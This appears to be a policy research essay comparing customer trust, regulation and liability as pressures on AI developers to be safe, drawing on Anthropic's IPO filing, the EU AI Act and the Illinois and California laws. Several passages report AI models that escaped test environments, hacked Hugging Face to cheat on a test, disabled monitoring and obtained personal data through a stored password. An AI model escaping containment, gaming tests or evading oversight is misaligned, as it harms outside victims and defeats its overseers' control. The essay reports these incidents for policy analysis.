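| Isolating models during internal tests | None that they can see | Anyone whose computers a model could reach | None that is public |

The safeguards in the first two rows matter because a false answer about a drug dose can kill a patient. But the worst dangers described in Anthropic's filing, such as chemical weapons and AI that resists human control, would mainly harm people who never bought its products.

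### What happened after the failures of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face met almost none of the conditions for customers to punish a failure. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* explains that the models escaped the test environment and stole information from Hugging Face to cheat on the test. One of them was unreleased, so a business comparing OpenAI's products could not have seen the danger. The victim was also an outsider, so it could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Hugging Face instead asked for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the models had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

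If the incident had driven many businesses to look for a more cautious supplier, Anthropic would have been an obvious choice. But its revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, by 45% to $16.8 billion, than in the second, when it more than doubled from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, mainly because of the quality of its models at the time and the dispute over keeping customers' data. He also mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

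None of these figures isolates the effect of the break-in. Some customers may have left OpenAI for Anthropic while others left Anthropic for better models, and companies that build products on one model may need months to move. Customers may also have blamed all AI developers, since Anthropic had suffered similar, less severe incidents. The figures do rule out a rush of customers to Anthropic large enough to outweigh everything else.

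OpenAI still took expensive precautions. It paused some training after the break-in, and in September it held back a new model that had done badly on safety tests. It may have worried about its reputation with customers, but it also had reason to fear the government and the courts. Its managers may also simply have been alarmed. Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage.

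On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Its IPO filing later that month described four models that had reached external computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. One found a stored password, took control of a system and obtained someone's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Third-quarter revenue can't show how customers reacted to either disclosure because the quarter had already ended.

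### How investors responded

Investors have a reason to care about safety if they expect a company to lose customers after failures. Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that investors should ask what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's ability to grow. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capabilities could outpace safety.

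Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite a public warning about its safety. The week before the sale, the company set a price range of $70 to $78. On November 18, a day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included prominent scientists. The final price was $83, above the range, and the offering was the largest on record. *Fortune* reported that the shares fell below that price within a week but were about 45% above it by December 4.

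Share prices can't isolate the effect of the statement either, because investors were also reacting to revenue figures, new models and doubts about the industry's spending on data centres. The price suggests only that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose much business over the criticism, and they could be wrong.

Shareholders who disagree with Anthropic about safety can do little except sell. Mowshowitz notes that its founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. This protects them from investors who want more safeguards as well as those who want fewer, so the public has to rely on the founders' judgement.

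### Distrust and rising use

Public distrust of AI has grown along with its use. In a Pew survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Edelman, a public relations firm, found that trust in AI worldwide fell from 61% in 2019 to 49% in its latest survey. Realtid's Swedish article *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* reports these figures, along with a CNBC poll in which most Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust nine prominent AI executives to act responsibly. Amodei has called the problem a crisis of trust.

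One reading is that this will seriously hurt the companies. Besides customers, they need land, electricity and permits, which people who never pay for AI can withhold. Realtid cites reports that technology companies now have to offer job guarantees and local investment to get data centres built, and Anthropic lists local opposition to data centres among the risks to its business. Angry voters can also elect politicians who want stricter laws.

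The other reading is that distrust hardly matters, because use has risen regardless. Anthropic gained thousands of large customers while public opinion was getting worse, and software developers used AI more while trusting it less. Most people who answer polls don't sign contracts for companies.

Both readings can be right, since distrust may have little effect on sales and still make it harder to build data centres. But neither supports claim 3 much. People near a planned data centre ask for jobs and investment, not for safer models. Realtid's explanations for the distrust include lost jobs, unwanted AI features, cheating in schools and the use of copyrighted work, and a safer model would fix few of these. Amodei suggests that AI could win sceptics over by contributing to breakthroughs such as cancer treatments, but a company could do that without making its models any harder to misuse.

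### Looking safe

Customers have little evidence to tell whether a developer is safe or only looks safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic used the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times in its filing, but warned that it could not promise to achieve that purpose. A draft of the filing described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but did not say how much the company spends on it. Anthropic did disclose that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. Without similar figures from other developers, a customer can't tell whether 6% is high or low, and computing power is a poor measure of work that depends partly on people.

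Promises can also win trust long before a company has to keep them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safety standard for one level of risk before it reached the level below. In May 2025 it released a model with protections for that lower level, but had not published everything the original promise required. The company said that it had replaced the 2023 policy. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the main list of policy changes did not clearly mention that the promise had been dropped. A marked-up document linked from the same page did, but few customers would have found it.

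Anthropic dropped a more important promise in February 2026. It had committed to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, and it replaced this with safety goals that it would publish and grade itself on. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His reasoning may be sound, because a pause by one developer could let a less careful one take the lead. But it means that competition weakened the commitment that was supposed to get competitors to raise their own safety standards.

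Actions that cost money are better evidence that a company cares about safety than promises are, because a company that only wanted to look safe would usually avoid them. In 2022 Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME estimates that the delay cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though it also gave the company credibility among people who worry about AI. In 2026 Anthropic postponed training a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. That probably made the public safer, but it also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that didn't care about the public might have done the same.

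Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough. He writes that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom, and he wants governments to require other leading developers to accept outside evaluators as Anthropic has. Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators even if its competitors don't, but it wants the industry to agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, because a company that slowed down by itself could lose customers to one that didn't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. Karpf considers this a good reason not to let the industry police itself.

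## How does the pull of trust compare with regulation and liability?

Regulation and liability can protect people who never buy a developer's products. The threat of losing customers seldom protects them. But both regulation and liability have gaps. American fines for breaking AI safety laws are small, Europe has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law in the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

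### Three reasons for a developer to be careful

A developer may take care because careless companies lose customers, because the state punishes carelessness, or because a court may make it pay for the damage. These pressures work in different ways:

| | Loss of custom | Rules | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose harm counts | Mainly customers' | Anyone's, if lawmakers thought of it | Anyone's, if they or the state can sue |
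| Who must find out what | Customers: which developer is safer | Officials: whether a developer broke a rule | Courts: who caused the harm |
| When it acts | Once customers notice and can switch | Before any harm, if the rule exists in time | Usually after the harm, often by years |
| How it fails | Good publicity passes for safety | Late rules, weak enforcement, political abuse | Bankrupt developers, missing evidence |

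Rules can take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the last of its requirements for high-risk systems won't apply until August 2028. But a government that already has the power it needs can act quickly. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that American export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, and that customers regained access on July 1.

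Officials who write rules also have to know which precautions work. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who can pick the cheapest one that prevents the harm. This is an advantage when developers understand their models much better than officials do.

### How liability changes the calculation

In the earlier example, a developer that cared only about profit would pay at most $0.6 million a year for a safety measure that saved outsiders $10 million. Suppose the outsiders now have a 50% chance of making it pay in full for a $1 billion failure. The measure lowers the yearly chance of that failure by one percentage point, so it saves the developer an average of:

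0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $5 million

The developer is now willing to pay up to $5.6 million for the measure, so it buys it for $3 million. Even a 24% chance of having to pay in full would be enough to make it buy the measure.

But a developer can't pay more than it has. If it has $300 million available for claims, liability adds $1.5 million instead of $5 million, and the total of $2.1 million is too little to justify the measure. The same limit applies to rich developers when the disaster is larger. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

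Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them. If criminals use a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, the victim has to find out which chatbot they used and show that its help mattered. The criminals might have used three, or found the same advice in a textbook. If such problems cut the chance of paying from 50% to 10%, liability adds only $1 million, and the developer again doesn't buy the measure. Courts could make up for this by awarding ten times the damage when a victim wins, but a developer is less likely to have $10 billion than $1 billion.

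### What California's suit against OpenAI tests

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also cited OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

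California's suit against OpenAI makes two legal claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do harm to companies, public bodies and people online that outweighs its value to society.

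If the nuisance claim succeeds, a state could act against a developer for endangering the public, without waiting for a catastrophe and tracing its cause. The case is less informative about how courts would handle disputed causes, because OpenAI itself announced that its models had carried out the attack.

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one violation against each defendant for each of a million people who had read a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give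 up any profits from the misconduct, which could cost far more than $400,000.

The suit could also make safety promises more credible. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. A developer that expects penalties for false promises has a reason to make only true ones. But Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own reports, such as an October report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring, so other developers may decide to publish less unless the law requires them to report such incidents.

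OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Anthropic's similar incidents lend some support to the first point. The effects of liability are hard to separate from other pressures, since OpenAI made many of these changes before California sued, perhaps partly because it expected legal trouble.

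### Can rules raise adoption by creating trust?

The EU hopes that its rules will get more people to use AI as well as protect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act's purpose is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission called a lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and wanted rules to create an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use AI. This adds a first step to claim 1, in which regulation creates the trust.

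In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the European Commission confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Its proposed AI Act banned AI with "unacceptable" risks and allowed high-risk AI on the market if the remaining risks were "acceptable". Suppose a developer's experts decide that it is acceptable for scanning software to miss 5% of tumours. Patients might accept only 2%, and the software might miss 10% after the hospital buys a new scanner. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness requires continuing checks and someone accountable for failures, so a label issued before sale can't establish it.

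They also object to who makes the judgement. Under the proposal, developers would assess many high-risk systems themselves. When they used an outside assessor, called a notified body, they could choose it and would pay its fee, as factories in Gujarat once did with their pollution auditors.

Laux and colleagues doubt that the Act can create trust by itself. If people accept a technology's risks because they trust the regulator, the regulator needs their trust first. Some safeguards may also reassure people without making them safer. For example, telling people that a human takes part in a decision can raise their trust even if that person has almost no influence on it. The article focuses on public services and the Commission's proposal, but a later critique, *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, finds that the final Act also sets no explicit goal for people's trust.

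Another obstacle is limited public knowledge of laws such as the AI Act, which *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports. The CE mark, which high-risk AI must carry, could help. Buyers already know it from toys and electrical goods, so they can recognise it without having heard of the Act. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the mark as a shortcut for judging whether a system deserves trust. The shortcut is reliable only if bad systems can't get the mark.

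### Experiments on official approval

The best experiment on this question compares approval with other things patients care about. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits six times. The researchers varied the visits at random and measured how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit:

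| Feature | Rise in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, rather than worse | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data, rather than no information | 11.9 |
| Approval by the FDA | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known private hospital group | 11.1 |
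| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Ratings of trust followed nearly the same pattern. FDA approval made a system more attractive, but no more than a private certificate did. Patients may respond to approval from any respected organisation, whether or not it can punish a developer.

Participants also knew how accurate each AI was. Real patients seldom do, so they might rely more on approval as a clue to accuracy. But every visit in the experiment involved AI, so the results don't show that approval would bring in people who now avoid it. They suggest that approval can move patients from one AI to another, as the accuracy labels did in the simulated market with ten AI systems.

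Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, addressed that question more directly. They showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app for detecting an irregular heartbeat. In one of their two experiments, patients judged a single label at a time, as they would when deciding whether to use a device. Information about regulatory approval, accuracy, a doctor's oversight and the app's advantages over usual care improved their ratings of trust and intention to use the app, making the odds of a higher rating 1.47 to 1.73 times as high.

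Information about privacy and how the company would manage malfunctions had less influence. If real customers react the same way, a developer gains more by advertising its regulatory approval than by improving its plans for malfunctions, unless the regulator requires good plans for approval.

Both experiments measured choices about imaginary products. Laux and colleagues describe a survey of Americans in which trust in governments, companies and other institutions to manage AI did not predict support for developing it. Rules could make people trust those institutions more without changing their views on AI much.

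### When users have reason to trust regulated AI

Trust in regulated AI is justified only if someone enforces the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between users, developers and regulators. Users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system. Developers choose whether to spend extra to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to spend the money needed to enforce the rules properly. Over time, people in each group copy the behaviour with the highest payoff.

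A developer does better by making its system safe if:

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

Here *u* is the penalty for unsafe AI, *x* is the share of users who adopt, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* is the extra cost of safety. In the researchers' main example, the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5. If everyone adopts, developers do better by building safe AI as long as more than a third of regulators enforce the rules.

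In the simplest version of the model, regulators get the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules, so cutting corners always pays them better. Raising the penalty doesn't help because no regulator imposes it. Users then adopt unsafe AI only if it does them more good than harm.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but the improvement may not last. Once most developers are safe, regulators have few unsafe ones to catch and stop looking, so unsafe developers return. In one example where everyone uses AI, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe.

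The most successful solution is for users to adopt AI only when its regulator has a good record. Regulators' funding depends on adoption, so bad regulators lose funding. With funding worth 4 and enforcement costing 0.5, a regulator has reason to keep working even when every developer is safe. If enforcement costs 5, the funding no longer covers it, and adoption can be lower than if users had ignored the regulator's record.

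This result gives users a sensible rule, but few could follow it, because people who have barely heard of the AI Act won't know which regulators enforce it well. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could tell them, and large companies could probably find out for themselves.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often, which is close to what claim 2 requires. Suppose a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its AI, and safety costs 1 each time. If a user always checks and leaves after the first unsafe result, a safe developer earns 3 per round, or 30 over ten rounds, while an unsafe one earns 4 once.

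But when all developers are safe, users see checking as a waste of effort and stop. An unsafe developer can then earn 40 over ten rounds, compared with 30 for a safe one. A penalty of 1.5 per round would cut the unsafe developer's earnings to 25, making safety more profitable again. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks easy enough for users to make at least occasionally.

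Both models leave out people who don't use the AI, so they can explain how rules protect a patient from bad software, but not how rules protect a company from an attack by someone else's agents. Both also assume that regulators who do their job penalise unsafe developers, although real regulators may not recognise an unsafe system.

### Compliance costs and Europe's delay

Rules can also reduce adoption by making AI more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year from each hospital, and compliance costs it $1 million a year. The developer recovers that cost only if the trust the rules create brings in at least 20 more hospitals. A developer with 500 hospital customers might find 20 more, but one with 15 would probably leave the market.

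The EU acknowledged the problem of cost when it amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" and postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

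The regulation's stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Companies faced a deadline without knowing exactly which tests would satisfy it, so the regulation is better evidence about the burden of unfinished rules than about the burden of safety. It also gives no figures for how much AI use the old deadline would have prevented.

The postponement also affects what can be sold after the deadline. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The EU included this exemption to give companies time to adjust, but it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards. A hospital could buy such a system in 2029 and wrongly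 assume that it had passed the new assessment.

### What current laws require developers to show

American states have concentrated on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure, while Illinois has added outside checks:

| Law | Main demands | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
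| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Disclosure and verification |
| EU high-risk duties | Manage risks, keep records and assess the system before sale | Both: some developers assess themselves, others need an outside body |

Illinois modelled much of its law on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a possible next phase of AI law, in which governments verify what developers disclose. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent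 danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

The law also helps employees report problems that an auditor might miss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must let staff raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates. Directors and officers must receive a quarterly summary, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

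But the audits have limits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that they test whether companies follow their own standards. A developer that promises little can pass easily. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but the developer still hires the auditor. The public will see only a summary or a redacted report.

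The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $3 million in revenue about every 34 minutes. A developer that could save $3 million by ignoring its own framework would still save at least $2 million after the fine for a first violation, even if Illinois was certain to catch it. The penalty would therefore fail the condition in Bashir and colleagues' model, though bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the developer's losses.

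### Who may evaluate the models?

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that would require outside evaluations of leading developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

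The payment rule addresses only part of the problem. If developers could choose their evaluators, even those on a fixed fee would have a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Critics also object to the government's limited power to act after an evaluator finds a danger. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The failure in the liability example does exactly $1 billion of damage, so it would fall just below the damage threshold. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

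The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Illinois could then lose its audits before the first one took place. In a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and that the company would revise the wording. He added that the draft preserved state common law on liability, so victims could still sue.

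In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a more mixed verdict from the policy researcher Charlie Bullock. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its provisions on evaluators' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. But he thought it much weaker on the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut down models in an emergency. He noted that there could be a good reason to limit these powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

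Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a stricter system in which governments set safety goals and require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting the goals, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed. The threat of losing a licence could serve the same purpose as the second team that rechecked auditors' readings in Gujarat, but only if officials can recognise a lenient regulator.

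Some proposals would also reward developers for passing a check. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offered developers a defence in some lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified them. In the liability example, suppose certification cut the chance of paying damages from 50% to 10%. The developer's yearly financial incentive to be careful would fall by $4 million. The public would gain only if the certifier required precautions worth more than those the developer would otherwise have taken.

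### How the three can strengthen one another

Audits and incident reports can give customers and courts the evidence they lack. Suppose published audits raise the chance that customers notice a failure and blame the right developer from 30% to 60%, and raise victims' chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The developer's yearly reason to prevent the $1 billion failure grows from $5.6 million to:

0.01 × 0.6 × $200 million + 0.01 × 0.7 × $1 billion = $8.2 million

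It would then buy an $8 million measure that neither its customers nor the courts could have made worthwhile before. The fine for skipping the audit only has to be large enough to get the audit done, because customers and the courts can supply the remaining incentive to buy the measure.

Liability can support rules. If a developer meets every legal requirement but knows of a danger that lawmakers missed, the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to act. Rules are most useful for disasters too large for any developer to pay for, because they can require precautions in advance. Customers can reward improvements beyond what the law requires, at least when those improvements help them.

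### When safety promises weaken the case for rules

A developer can also use a reputation for safety to argue that strict rules are unnecessary. Lawmakers may leave a company alone if it already publishes a framework and invites evaluators. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it wants, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) describes the draft bill as an attempt to concentrate power in one comparatively friendly agency and stop states from passing stronger laws. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Mowshowitz accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. According to the NYU Stern Center, New York lawmakers passed an audit requirement but removed it during months of negotiations strongly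 influenced by the industry.

Anthropic's record doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* that in 2025 the company lobbied against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, angering White House officials. Anthropic and OpenAI also stayed out of the technology industry's campaign against the Illinois law, which a company that wanted only to avoid rules would probably have joined.

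Lobbying figures can't show whether Anthropic wants binding outside checks, because a company can spend money to strengthen a law or to weaken it. The revised bill will be better evidence. If Anthropic does want such checks, it can leave the Illinois audits in force until a federal law requires audits that are at least as strict.
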